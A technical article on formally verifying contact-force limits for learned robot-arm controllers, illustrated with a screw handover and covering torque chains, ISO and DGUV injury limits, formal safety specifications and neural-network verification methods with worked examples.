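# Formal verification of force limits in learned robot controllers

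## How a learned controller produces force, and what verification means

Formal verification of force limits in learned robot controllers means proving mathematically that a robot arm cannot press, strike or clamp harder than a stated limit while a neural network controls it. In robot learning, engineers train this network, called a policy, on human demonstrations or by trial and error against a numerical reward, until it maps camera images and joint readings to motions. The proof relies on formal methods, a family of techniques from computer science and control theory. Nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, so an engineer cannot tell from its code how hard the arm will push in a situation that training did not include.

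When a robot arm takes a small object, such as a screw, from a person's open palm, the gripper's fingers will probably touch the hand. Safety therefore has to mean limiting the contact force, the force between the robot and whatever it touches, rather than forbidding contact. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built with a small six-joint arm called the UR3e. Its policy receives nine numbers (the positions of the gripper and the hand, and the gripper's velocity) and outputs three, which are displacements of the gripper along each axis, not forces.

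### From action to contact force

Several conversions separate that displacement from the pressure on the palm. A calculation known as inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that would put the gripper at the desired point. The low-level controller, a fast conventional control loop, then drives the joints towards those angles. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, give the equation for a seven-joint Franka arm whose policy issues a new action every 40 milliseconds:

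τ = Kp (q′ − q) − Kv v + τc

Here τ is the commanded torque, q′ is the target joint position, q is the measured position, and v is the joint velocity. Kp is a stiffness, Kv is a damping, and τc corrects for the forces that arise from the arm's own rotation. Each joint therefore behaves like a damped spring stretched between its measured angle and its target. The robot converts the commanded torque to motor current, the motor converts the current to torque, and the gearbox multiplies that torque by its ratio and loses part of it to friction. The torque that reaches the arm can therefore differ from the commanded torque, and a proof about commanded torque applies to the joint only with a bound on that difference.

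The arm's geometry determines how joint torques translate into contact force. When the arm is at rest and pressing, the joint torques, minus those that hold the arm up against gravity, balance the contact force F through τ = JᵀF, where the matrix J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. For a single joint this is the lever rule, so 5 newton-metres hold 10 newtons at half a metre. The equation leaves out the effect of the arm's motion. At impact, the arm's momentum causes a short peak in force that depends on the arm's speed, its reflected mass (the mass it appears to have at that point and in that direction) and the softness of the hand. A torque limit therefore limits sustained pressing fairly directly but limits the impact force poorly.

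### What the policy outputs

The length of this chain depends on the kind of action.

| Policy output | What turns it into torque | What sets the pressing force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Almost nothing | The torque and the arm's posture |
| Velocity | A damping gain | The gain and the shortfall in speed |
| Position or displacement | A fixed stiffness | The stiffness and the position error |
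| Position and stiffness | A stiffness that the policy selects | The product of two network outputs |
| Reference force | A force-control loop | The accuracy of that loop and its sensing |

Torque outputs would suit verification best, because a bound on the network's output would nearly be a bound on commanded torque, but they are the least common in manipulation. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, attribute this to high dimensionality and the amount of data that torque-level learning needs, and describe a position-based low-level controller as standard practice. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that position control leaves the dynamics to the controller, while velocity and torque control require more of the policy.

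A growing number of policies also output a stiffness. *CompVLA* (2026) starts with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a spoken or written instruction into motions, and adds a branch that predicts stiffness and a virtual displacement at each step. Other policies predict a reference force, which according to *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) makes most sense when the policy sends it to an explicit force controller. Still, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) focuses mainly on position-controlled arms, because most policies run on them, and proposes adding compliance below the policy with a touch sensor that shifts the position target.

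### Why a few millimetres matter

If the policy places its target 5 millimetres below the surface of the palm, the arm cannot reach it and the low-level controller keeps pushing. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues, 2026) gives the force as the stiffness times the tracking error, and treats errors of a few millimetres as unavoidable when a policy works from camera images. In *Imp-ACT* (2026), a policy that adjusts its own stiffness wiped a surface with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre across the direction of motion and a peak of 554 along it. At those values, a 5-millimetre error produces 1 and 2.8 newtons. An arm with a stiff position loop, assumed here to be 20,000 newtons per metre, would produce 100 newtons. That 100-newton figure assumes a rigid surface. Flesh also yields, and if it is only as stiff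 as the arm, the force halves.

The policy's error may be larger than five millimetres. In 30 reaching trials with the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues measured mean final errors of 17, 27 and 42 millimetres along the three axes. An error that leaves the gripper short of the palm only makes the grasp fail, but one that puts the target beyond the palm makes the arm press on it. The position-control baselines in *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) failed in both directions, losing contact and pressing too hard.

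Whether a bound on each action also bounds the force depends on the point from which the controller measures the action. Azimi and colleagues add each joint increment to the current measured angle, so the spring can never stretch by more than one increment. Their largest increment on the real arm in the picking task was 0.06 radian. With an assumed joint stiffness of 600 newton-metres per radian, the spring term is at most 36 newton-metres, or 72 newtons at half a metre from that joint. Cufino and colleagues instead integrate the policy's velocity commands into a target that keeps moving after the arm has stalled. At 50 millimetres per second, one second against an obstacle stretches the spring by 50 millimetres, however small each command was. They therefore cap the error between the target and the arm's position, which gives a maximum force equal to the stiffness times the cap. They call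 this maximum a local, quasi-static estimate because, without force feedback, the stiffness at the gripper changes with the arm's posture.

Prediction errors can also add up before any contact. Many policies output a chunk of future steps at once. Feng and colleagues prove that if each step is relative to the one before, the worst-case error grows with the length of the chunk, reaching nearly seven times the prediction noise for a ten-step chunk. Measuring every step from the robot's state at the start of the chunk removes this growth.

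A low force limit can hurt performance on tasks that need effort. Cufino and colleagues add a layer beneath an unmodified policy that raises stiffness along the direction of the task when the arm stalls. This increased success at unscrewing caps and pushing a part along a groove from 52% to 90%. A proof of a force limit for such a robot has to use the highest stiffness the layer can reach, because the nominal stiffness no longer bounds the force.

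### Training, testing and proof

The obvious remedy is to penalise force during training, and it helps a good deal. In the simulations of Mulkana and colleagues, a policy with a reward only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. A force term cut this to 13%, and further terms for smooth and well-paced motion brought it to 0.2%. (They also count one violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%.)

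The form of the penalty explains why the design does not guarantee a figure of zero. Their safety reward on contact is 50 minus the force in newtons, both above and below the 50-newton threshold. A contact at 60 newtons therefore scores 50 points less than one at 10, while reaching the object earns a bonus of 500. The reward does not make 50 newtons a hard limit. The learning algorithm also maximises an average, in which many gentle contacts can offset a rare hard one. The designers concluded that the policy alone could not guarantee safety, and they added a separate safeguard for the real robot.

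With that safeguard, the experimenters ran 360 handovers, with twelve participants, five objects, two poses and three repetitions, and every measured force stayed below 10 newtons. This is good evidence for similar people who behave the same way. But the participants had been told to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to help the pickup. The experimenters did not test a distracted person who raises a hand quickly. More trials would narrow the gap but not close it, because hand positions and speeds vary continuously and no finite set of trials can cover them all. Alongside proof methods, Deshmukh discusses falsification, a more targeted kind of testing that searches for a case that violates the requirement. If the search finds none, there could still be a violation among the cases it did not try.

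Formal verification uses an argument that covers every case instead of testing a list of cases. Liu (2024), in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, adopts a definition of it as checking whether a model of the system satisfies a specification. For safety, Liu expresses this check in terms of sets. The reachable set R(t) contains all the states that the model can enter by time t from the permitted starting states under the permitted disturbances. The set B(t) contains the unsafe states, which here are those in which the contact force exceeds the limit. The safety property holds if R(t) and B(t) share no state at any time.

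For the handover, a theorem of this kind might be that the contact force stays below the limit for every hand position in a given box, every hand speed up to a given value and every palm stiffness in a given range. If any of these assumptions fails, for example because the person moves faster than the given value, the theorem gives no information about the force. The proof is also about equations, not the physical arm, so a separate argument has to show that the equations include everything the arm does.

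*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical support and empirical evidence, and finds that formal support is weak for long manipulation tasks with much contact. With policies that follow spoken instructions, people just as often mistake a sensible plan for a safe one. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) points out that a sensible plan can still produce an unsafe contact. For example, a policy that correctly refuses to snatch a knife may press too hard when it takes a screw.

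### Verified, falsified, unknown

The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. *FAME* (2026) calls a verifier sound if every property it certifies holds, and complete if it can certify every property that holds. A force limit depends on soundness because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous controller. An incomplete verifier wastes effort and may reject a good controller.

Most practical verifiers achieve soundness through over-approximation. Computing the exact set of outputs of a large network usually takes too much computation, so the verifier computes a simpler, larger set that certainly contains it. If every member of the larger set respects the limit, then every real output does too, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. For example, the handover policy might never command a downward step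 of more than 4 millimetres for any hand position in the box, while the verifier can show only that the step is at most 6 millimetres.

- With a limit of 7 millimetres the answer is "verified".
- With a limit of 5 the property is true, yet the bound is too loose to prove it, and the answer is "unknown".
- With a limit of 3 the property is false. The answer becomes "falsified" once a search finds a hand position for which the network commands more than 3 millimetres, and until then it too is "unknown".

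An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence of either danger or safety. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the annual competition for these programs awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that claims a violation must provide the input that causes it, and the organisers check the claim by running the network on that input.

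A valid counterexample identifies a state in which the network would issue a bad command, but the robot may never reach that state. For example, the counterexample may pair a gripper position with a velocity that the arm never has at that position.

Many proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the robot's processor rounds at every step, so a proof that is sound in theory may not hold for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of the computation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows a deployment environment, built by an adversary, in which the same theoretical network gives different answers. A margin between the proven bound and the force limit should absorb ordinary rounding, but it doesn't protect against a deployment built to misbehave.

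### Where a limit can act

The crudest way to impose the limit at the network's output is to clip it, as Mulkana and colleagues do by capping the size of each displacement. This needs no proof. Verification is worthwhile when the requirement depends on the situation, for instance when steps must be short whenever the gripper is near the hand. Both methods give guarantees about commands, and deriving a force limit from them requires accounting for the stiffness, posture and momentum described above.

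Proving the limit for the closed loop requires a model of the policy, the low-level controller, the arm and the hand. The proof follows them through time as each action changes the next observation. This approach comes closest to what the person holding the screw cares about, but it is also the most demanding and depends on a believable model of contact.

A safety filter makes it unnecessary to analyse the network. It sits between the policy and the robot, checks each action and replaces any that could break the limit. The filter in the handover experiments, for example, slows the gripper whenever its kinetic energy would exceed a set maximum. The safety argument holds however bad the policy is, provided that the filter's own model is right. Zhang and colleagues observe that the physical safety of contact in current vision-language-action systems still depends on such filters and on compliant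 control, and that the language model contributes nothing to it.

The last place is the hardware, where current limits, torque monitoring and brakes act even when the software is wrong. These protections are imprecise, though. A torque limit high enough for the arm to lift its own weight at full stretch may let the arm, when folded close to its base, exert far more force than a palm should bear.

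## Writing the force limit as a checkable statement

The handover policy's designers trained it against a threshold of 50 newtons. A verifier needs an exact set of unsafe states, and several sets fit the sentence "The robot never exceeds 50 N." It could limit the force that the commanded torques would produce with the arm at rest, the force that the joints deliver, or the contact force on the palm. These forces differ most at impact, when the arm's momentum adds to the force from the motors.

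### What "never exceeds 50 N" leaves open

The effect on the skin also depends on the area of contact. ISO 10218-1, a robot safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has included a 50 N limit since 2025. A robot belongs to the standard's Class I if its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, its tool can move no faster than 250 mm/s and it can press with no more than 50 N, all without relying on safety functions. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reports that the standard's final draft gives two minimum contact areas for measuring that force, 0.5 cm² in an annex and 1 cm² in a table. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm² over the smaller area and 50 N/cm² over the larger.

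Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, a robot must meet both a force limit and a pressure limit. The pressure limit covers contact with edges and corners, while the force limit covers broad or padded surfaces, which barely load the skin but can still overload the tissue beneath. In most applications the critical case is a clamped hand or lower arm, where pressure is usually the deciding quantity because tools and workpieces have edges. A controller proven to stay within the force limit can therefore still exceed the pressure limit.

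The terms "transient" and "quasi-static" can confuse duration with contact type because they are used in two ways. ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calls a contact quasi-static if the robot can clamp the body part and transient if the body part can recoil. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms for two phases of a single contact. The transient phase is the first 0.5 seconds, and the quasi-static phase is everything after it. The paper calls the contact itself constrained if the person is trapped and unconstrained if the person can move away. This vocabulary suits a proof better because a trapped hand is subjected to a peak force and then a sustained one, and each needs a limit.

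The force limit may also depend on how often the contact happens. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with moving machine parts, has separate limits for contacts that can happen at any frequency and for those that happen to a person at most once a day. An impact of 50 N would exceed the draft's 44 N limit for frequent contacts but meet its 120 N limit for rare ones. A sustained force of 50 N would exceed both the 22 N limit for frequent contacts and the 43 N limit for rare ones. The draft excludes sharp edges and contact above the shoulders. It has no official standing yet, and by February 2026 ISO had referred it back to the committee.

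The statement also needs to specify whether "force" means the raw or the filtered signal. DGUV asks testers to sample the signal at 1 kHz or more and pass it through a 100 Hz low-pass filter. In the crash tests reported in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), the impact peak on a dummy's head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and such a filter can change the height of a peak that short. A theorem about the raw force therefore concerns a slightly different quantity from the one testers measure.

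### The limit as a formula

Safety standards state their requirements in ordinary language, so these must be translated into mathematical form before formal methods can be applied. Liu describes temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, as the typical choice. It distinguishes safety specifications, about what must always hold, from liveness specifications, about what must eventually happen. A force limit is a safety specification, and a robot that never moves would satisfy it. "The gripper eventually takes the screw" is a liveness specification and requires separate evidence.

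In its worst-case form the limit reads:

∀ x₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ w ∈ W, ∀ h ∈ H, ∀ t ∈ [0, t_end], ∀ i, j: Fᵢⱼ(t) ≤ Lᵢⱼ

The symbol ∀ means "for all". X₀ is the set of starting states, W is the set of permitted disturbances (such as friction, sensor noise and tracking error), and H is the set of permitted motions of the person. Fᵢⱼ(t) is the contact force between robot part i and body part j at time t, and is zero when they do not touch. Lᵢⱼ is the limit for that pair. It takes one value during the first 0.5 seconds of a contact and a lower one afterwards, and may also depend on whether the body part is trapped. The statement is about one fixed network, so it does not quantify over policies, and retraining the network requires a new proof.

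Thumm and colleagues write their requirement in almost this form, but with energy in place of force. They require that at every moment, for every robot link and every body part, either the two cannot touch or the link's kinetic energy is below the threshold for that pair. An energy limit is easier to check than a force limit because it depends on the robot's motion before contact, so there is no need to simulate the collision.

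How useful the statement is depends on the sets after the ∀ signs. If H contains only motionless hands, the theorem may be easy to prove but useless at a workbench. Thumm and colleagues take an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second from a machinery standard. If H contains every hand motion up to that speed, the theorem may be false for any robot, because a person can strike a stationary arm. Thumm and colleagues therefore also assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact.

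A probabilistic limit replaces "for all" with a distribution D over starting states, disturbances and human motions:

Pr over (x₀, w, h) ~ D [ ∃ t, i, j: Fᵢⱼ(t) > Lᵢⱼ ] ≤ ε

In words, the probability that a run exceeds the force limit at least once is at most ε. The "there exists" sign ∃ must be inside the brackets so that ε bounds the probability for the whole run rather than for each control step. A ten-second run with a step every 40 milliseconds has 250 steps, so a 0.1% chance of excess force at each step could make the chance for the whole run as high as 25%.

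The claim must also name its unit of exposure. At 100 handovers an hour, a probability of 0.1% per handover means one excessive contact every ten hours on average. Liu cites an argument that failure probabilities below 10⁻⁸ are necessary where human behaviour is uncertain, and that existing learning methods cannot compute accurate confidence bounds at that level. Any ε estimated from trials also has a confidence level, which describes how reliable the estimate is, not how the robot behaves.

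### Where the numbers come from

Most of the limits for people are based on a pain study at the University of Mainz, which involved 100 subjects and 29 body areas, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*. The researchers pressed a flat metal surface of 1.4 cm², with edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm, against the body. ISO/TS 15066 turned the results into force and pressure limits for clamping, with scaling factors that convert them into limits for impact. According to a presentation by the research institute Fraunhofer IFF, volunteer studies support some of the values, while others come from the literature without verification. ISO added a note that it expected the values to change in future editions.

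ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, succeeds the specification and absorbs most of its requirements. The contact limits are now in Annex M, which ISO labels informative, so its numbers are guidance and not requirements in themselves. The standard covers workplaces where the operators are working adults, such as a handover at a factory bench but not in a kitchen. It excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application, with its tool, workpiece and task, can be validated as collaborative. By the same reasoning, a force claim about a policy is incomplete unless it also specifies the application.

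The table gives energy limits in joules compiled by Thumm and colleagues. The blunt values come from the final draft of the 2025 standard, so anyone writing a claim should check them against the published annex. The sharp values, except those for free contact with the face, come from laboratory studies by Kirschner and colleagues.

| Contact | Hand | Lower arm | Upper arm | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
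| Blunt, trapped or free | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Edge, trapped | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wedge, trapped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sheet, trapped | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Edge, free | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Wedge, free | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Sheet, free | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

### Too high for sharp tools, too low for free impacts

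For a trapped hand, the edge limit is about 25 times lower than the blunt limit. Kirschner and colleagues had tested edged and pointed objects on substitutes for living tissue and found that the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage. The accuracy of the values depends on how closely the substitute matches human skin, which Thumm and colleagues assume behaves like the skin of an animal's dew claw.

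The energy limit for a free hand is higher for a wedge (2.0 joules) than for a blunt surface (0.49 joules) because the wedge limit marks injury to the skin, while the blunt limit marks the onset of pain. A claim that uses the higher limit should therefore include a statement that it permits a painful blow.

Energy may also be too simple a measure of injury. *Biomechanisch sichere Geschwindigkeitsregelung für die Mensch-Roboter Interaktion* (Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues, 2013, in German) reports 276 drop tests on pig abdominal tissue with a wedge and two spheres. The researchers set the limit at a bruise with unbroken skin and fitted a line to the permitted speed for each shape, v_max = c₁m + c₂, where m is the colliding mass and c₁ is negative. They then shifted each line until all the damaging impacts lay above it. A fixed energy limit T would instead give the curve v_max = √(2T/m).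 They preferred to work from observed injuries because injury mechanisms are complex. However, dead tissue has no muscle tension and cannot show pain.

Other critics found the limits too strict. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 allowed people to work with robots if the tool moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, or if the robot's power stayed within 80 watts or its static force within 150 N. The 2009 crash tests used a 14 kg arm at up to 2 metres per second, and every injury index for the dummy's head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the mildest category. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that the ISO limits were needlessly restrictive for blunt, free impacts. They also found that clamping could be seriously dangerous even with a light arm, if the arm is near a posture where it can exert very large forces.

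Both criticisms can be right, because a single limit cannot suit both a free hand and a trapped one. The final draft of the 2025 standard keeps the 0.25 m/s rule as a reduced-speed mode, but Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force thresholds even at that speed.

### From contact energy to force

An energy limit can be turned into a force limit by treating the body part as a spring. Suppose that a table holds the hand from behind, that the hand has stiffness K, and that the robot arrives with kinetic energy T. The hand compresses by a distance x until the robot stops. At that moment the spring stores all the energy, so ½Kx² = T and x = √(2T/K). The force in a spring is Kx, which gives

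F = √(2KT)

Thumm and colleagues take the same formula from the final draft of ISO 10218-2. For the hand, DGUV lists a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the vendor guide InMotion's *Cobot Safety* attributes that value to ISO/TS 15066. With the blunt limit of 0.49 joules,

F = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.49) ≈ 271 N

and the hand compresses by 3.6 millimetres. The same calculation for a trapped hand gives 128 N for a sheet, 87 N for a wedge and 55 N for an edge. These three figures are rougher, since a sharp object sinks into the skin more easily than the blunt-contact stiffness implies. In the other direction, a 50 N limit corresponds to F²/2K, or 0.017 joules. The handover threshold is therefore much stricter than the blunt limit for a hand but barely stricter than the edge limit.

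A larger K gives a larger force, so a worst-case claim should use the stiffest tissue it covers. DGUV accepts 75 N/mm for all measurements if the head and neck are out of reach, and requires 150 N/mm for the forehead. It also reports that changing the spring in the measuring device altered the measured forces only slightly. But for a pure impact, the formula predicts that the peak force falls by 27% when K drops from 75 N/mm to 40 N/mm, the value for the lower arm. One possible reason for the difference is that the motors, rather than the arm's momentum, produced much of the force in those measurements.

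The formula leaves out the motors altogether. If they keep pushing with a constant force P while the hand compresses, they add energy Px to the impact. The balance becomes T + Px = ½Kx², and the peak force is

F = P + √(P² + 2KT)

With a contact energy T of 0.49 joules, a motor push of 50 N raises the peak force from 271 to 326 N. The effect is stronger at low limits. To stay within 50 N, the contact energy can be at most 0.017 joules without a push, but only 0.010 joules if the motors push with 10 N. A sudden push of 25 N brings the peak force to 50 N even if the gripper starts at rest against the skin, because the robot arm gains speed as the person's hand compresses. Damping in the tissue would lower these peaks, but a worst-case claim can include it only if the model has a proven minimum for the damping.

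### When the hand can move away

A free hand recoils, so only part of the robot's energy goes into compressing it. Let m_R be the mass that the robot presents at the contact point, m_H the mass of the hand, and v the speed at which they approach each other. To keep the algebra short, let the hand be at rest. At the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed u, and conservation of momentum gives u = m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy that remains from the initial ½m_R v² leaves ½μv² for the spring, where

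μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. Putting this energy into F = √(2KT) gives

F = v √(μK)

For a trapped hand, m_H is in effect infinite, μ equals m_R, and the formula returns to the clamped case.

Thumm and colleagues calculated a robot mass of 4.26 kg at the contact point in one of their experiments, and they quote 0.6 kg for a hand and 5.6 kg for a whole arm from the draft standard. With these values, a robot with 0.49 joules of kinetic energy moves at 0.48 metres per second. It hits a trapped hand with 271 N and a free hand with 95 N. If the person holds the wrist and elbow stiff, so that the whole arm recoils, the force is 204 N. A claim about free contact therefore has to state the mass it assumes for the person's hand or arm. For a 50 N limit, the permitted approach speed is 0.25 metres per second against a free hand and 0.09 against a trapped one.

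The speed v includes the person's own movement. A free hand that strikes a stationary robot at 1.6 metres per second would experience 318 N in this model, and a controller could prevent this only by moving the arm away in time.

Reacting to the contact does not lower the peak force either. In the trapped case with the 4.26 kg robot, the force peaks about 12 milliseconds after first touch. The policies described earlier issue an action every 40 milliseconds, and the contact reaction in Thumm and colleagues' experiments took up to 100 milliseconds. A proof of the transient limit therefore has to show that mass and speed are restricted before the robot touches anyone.

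### How heavy the arm is at the contact point

The mass m_R is the reflected mass. It depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow, and its definition is

m_R = 1 / (nᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ n)

where n is a unit vector in the direction of contact, J is the same matrix as in τ = JᵀF, and B is the arm's inertia matrix, which describes how its mass resists acceleration of the joints. For one joint with rotational inertia I and a contact at distance r, the formula reduces to I/r². An arm with an inertia of 1 kg·m² acts like 4 kg at half a metre from the joint and like 16 kg at a quarter of a metre.

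The basic method in the draft standard replaces this calculation with half the robot's total mass. Thumm and colleagues report that Kirschner and colleagues showed this rule to be incorrect and recommended the reflected mass. For the 14 kg arm in the 2009 crash tests, the rule gives 7 kg, while the reflected mass in the test posture was about 4 kg. This errs on the safe side, overstating the force on a trapped body part by about a third. As an arm approaches full extension, however, its reflected mass along its length grows without bound, so half the robot's mass becomes far too low. Liu cites several works that found the conversions between force, energy and speed in ISO/TS 15066 inaccurate and potentially dangerous.

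The reflected mass is difficult to use in a proof because it depends on the direction of contact, which nobody knows before an accident. Averaging over directions, as some researchers have proposed, does not guarantee that the limit holds in the worst direction. For contact at the gripper, it is safer to limit the kinetic energy of the whole arm, which is at least ½m_R v² in every direction. This lowers the permitted speed in postures where much of the arm's motion is not towards the person.

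### A complete claim

The table gives the values for a claim about the handover. The 50 N threshold comes from the policy's training, the stiffness from DGUV, and the contact area from the Class I test. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

| Part of the claim | Handover of a screw |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed policy, its low-level controller and gains, the UR3e arm, the gripper and the screw |
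| Quantity | Unfiltered contact force, in newtons |
| Place | Gripper fingers against the palm or fingers of one hand |
| Contact surface | Blunt, at least 0.5 cm²; the screw's tip stays behind the fingertips |
| Limit and duration | 50 N at every instant, in the first 0.5 s and afterwards |
| Contact type | Constrained or unconstrained |
| Starting states | Gripper at rest, at least 100 mm from the hand; hand anywhere in a 300 mm cube |
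| Person | Hand stiffness up to 75 N/mm; hand speed up to 20 mm/s near the gripper |
| Arm | Reflected mass up to 4.3 kg in every posture and direction that the task uses |
| Length of run | 10 s |
| Strength | Every permitted run, or a stated probability and confidence |

The worst-case claim is then that, for every starting state, hand motion and disturbance in these ranges, the force between the gripper fingers and the hand stays at or below 50 N throughout the 10-second run. The probabilistic claim is that, with 99% confidence, the force exceeds 50 N at some point in at most 0.1% of runs drawn from the same distribution as the trials.

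From a claim written this way, an engineer can see what the controller has to achieve. If the motors push with no more than 10 N during the impact, the gripper and a trapped hand may approach each other at up to 68 millimetres per second. Up to 20 of that may come from the hand, which leaves 48 for the gripper. After the peak, the motors may push harder if the force rises slowly and stays below 50 N. Changing the gripper, the gains or the network voids the claim, and wear can void it too. DGUV lists worn joints and brakes, along with new programs and parts, among the reasons contact loads change during a robot's working life.

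## Bounding the torque the network can command

The speeds permitted in the handover claim assume that the motors push with no more than 10 N during the impact. The cheapest way to limit a motor's push is a clamp, a line of code just before the motor drives that replaces any torque beyond a limit with the limit itself:

τ_out = min(max(τ, −τ_max), τ_max)

With τ_max = 25 N·m, the clamp reduces a request for 26 N·m or 4,000 N·m to 25 N·m. This limit holds for any network, however large or badly trained, and any input, so it requires no proof about the network.

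### What a clamp leaves open

Clamping the total commanded torque limits the sum of its spring, damping and correction terms. If the policy outputs displacements, clipping those instead limits only the spring term, and the other two can add to it. The code must also handle NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Ordering comparisons with NaN are always false, so the instruction "if the torque is above 25, set it to 25" lets NaN through to the motor drive.

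A fixed clamp must also allow enough torque for the most demanding task. Holding a 3 kg part half a metre from a joint takes about 15 N·m, so the clamp on that joint must allow at least that much, even though taking a screw from a person's palm needs far less. An engineer can lower the clamp near people, but if it drops below 15 N·m while the arm is holding the part, the arm sinks, perhaps onto the person's hand.

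Verifying the network can give tighter bounds than the clamp in chosen situations. For example, a proof might show that the network never commands more than 5 N·m while the gripper is within 50 mm of the hand, although the clamp would allow 25 N·m. Verification can also prove that the network's commands stay below the clamp's limit throughout a region of inputs. The clamp then never alters the policy's behaviour in that region, which simplifies any later proof about the robot's motion.

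In both cases the verifier searches for a counterexample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the general form as checking whether any input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a set Y of unsafe outputs. The survey calls this step-wise verification because it checks a single decision and ignores what the robot does next.

The set X usually has to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, but "within 50 mm of the hand" describes a ball. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rewrite such conditions for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first in the 2026 competition. The engineer draws a box around the ball and uses the verifier to try to prove that, at every point in the box, either the distance to the hand is more than 50 mm or the torque is at most 5 N·m.

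### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a policy has two inputs, a position error e and a velocity v, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It requests the torque

τ = 10·(ReLU(e + v) + ReLU(e − v)) N·m

where ReLU(z), the most common building block in verified networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to prove that τ never exceeds 25 N·m.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each operation's output from the ranges of its inputs. Both e + v and e − v lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, their sum between 0 and 4, and the torque between 0 and 40 N·m. This bound is sound but too high, because the method doesn't track that both ReLUs depend on the same v. Reaching 40 N·m would require v = 1 in the first ReLU and v = −1 in the second, which is impossible.

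Linear bound propagation keeps that record by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

(e + v)/2 + 1 + (e − v)/2 + 1 = e + 2

The terms in v cancel, and since e is at most 1, the torque is at most 30 N·m. This bound is tighter than 40 N·m, but still too loose to prove the limit.

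Any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower line. The choice affects the lower bound on the torque, which matters because a joint can also push too hard in the negative direction. This bound is −20 N·m with α = 1 for both ReLUs, and 0 N·m, the exact minimum, with α = 0 for both. In larger networks, α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes automatically, and the "α" in its name refers to them. Some other verifiers use zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of directions in which the values can vary together. The usual zonotope rule for a ReLU gives a range of −10 to 30 N·m for this network.

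α,β-CROWN starts at the output and replaces ReLUs with lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. Affine operations, which only multiply by constants and add, pass through without loss. For a policy that outputs displacements, the engineer can therefore append the low-level controller's spring and damping terms to the network and bound the torque directly, with the joint velocity as an extra input.

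### Splitting the problem

The bound of 30 is loose because each straight line has to cover both halves of a ReLU's graph. Branch and bound removes this looseness by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Splitting on both ReLUs gives four cases:

| ReLU(e + v) | ReLU(e − v) | Torque in N·m | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 20e | 20 |
| Active | Zero | 10(e + v) | 20 |
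| Zero | Active | 10(e − v) | 20 |
| Zero | Zero | 0 | 0 |

The torque therefore never exceeds 20 N·m, a value the network reaches at e = 1. This proves the 25 N·m limit, which neither intervals nor a single linear pass could do, so a clamp at 25 N·m never engages. Splitting on only one of the ReLUs is not enough, because if e + v is positive and the straight line still replaces the other ReLU, the bound remains 30 N·m. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to its method for including the conditions of each case, such as e + v ≥ 0, in the bound calculation.

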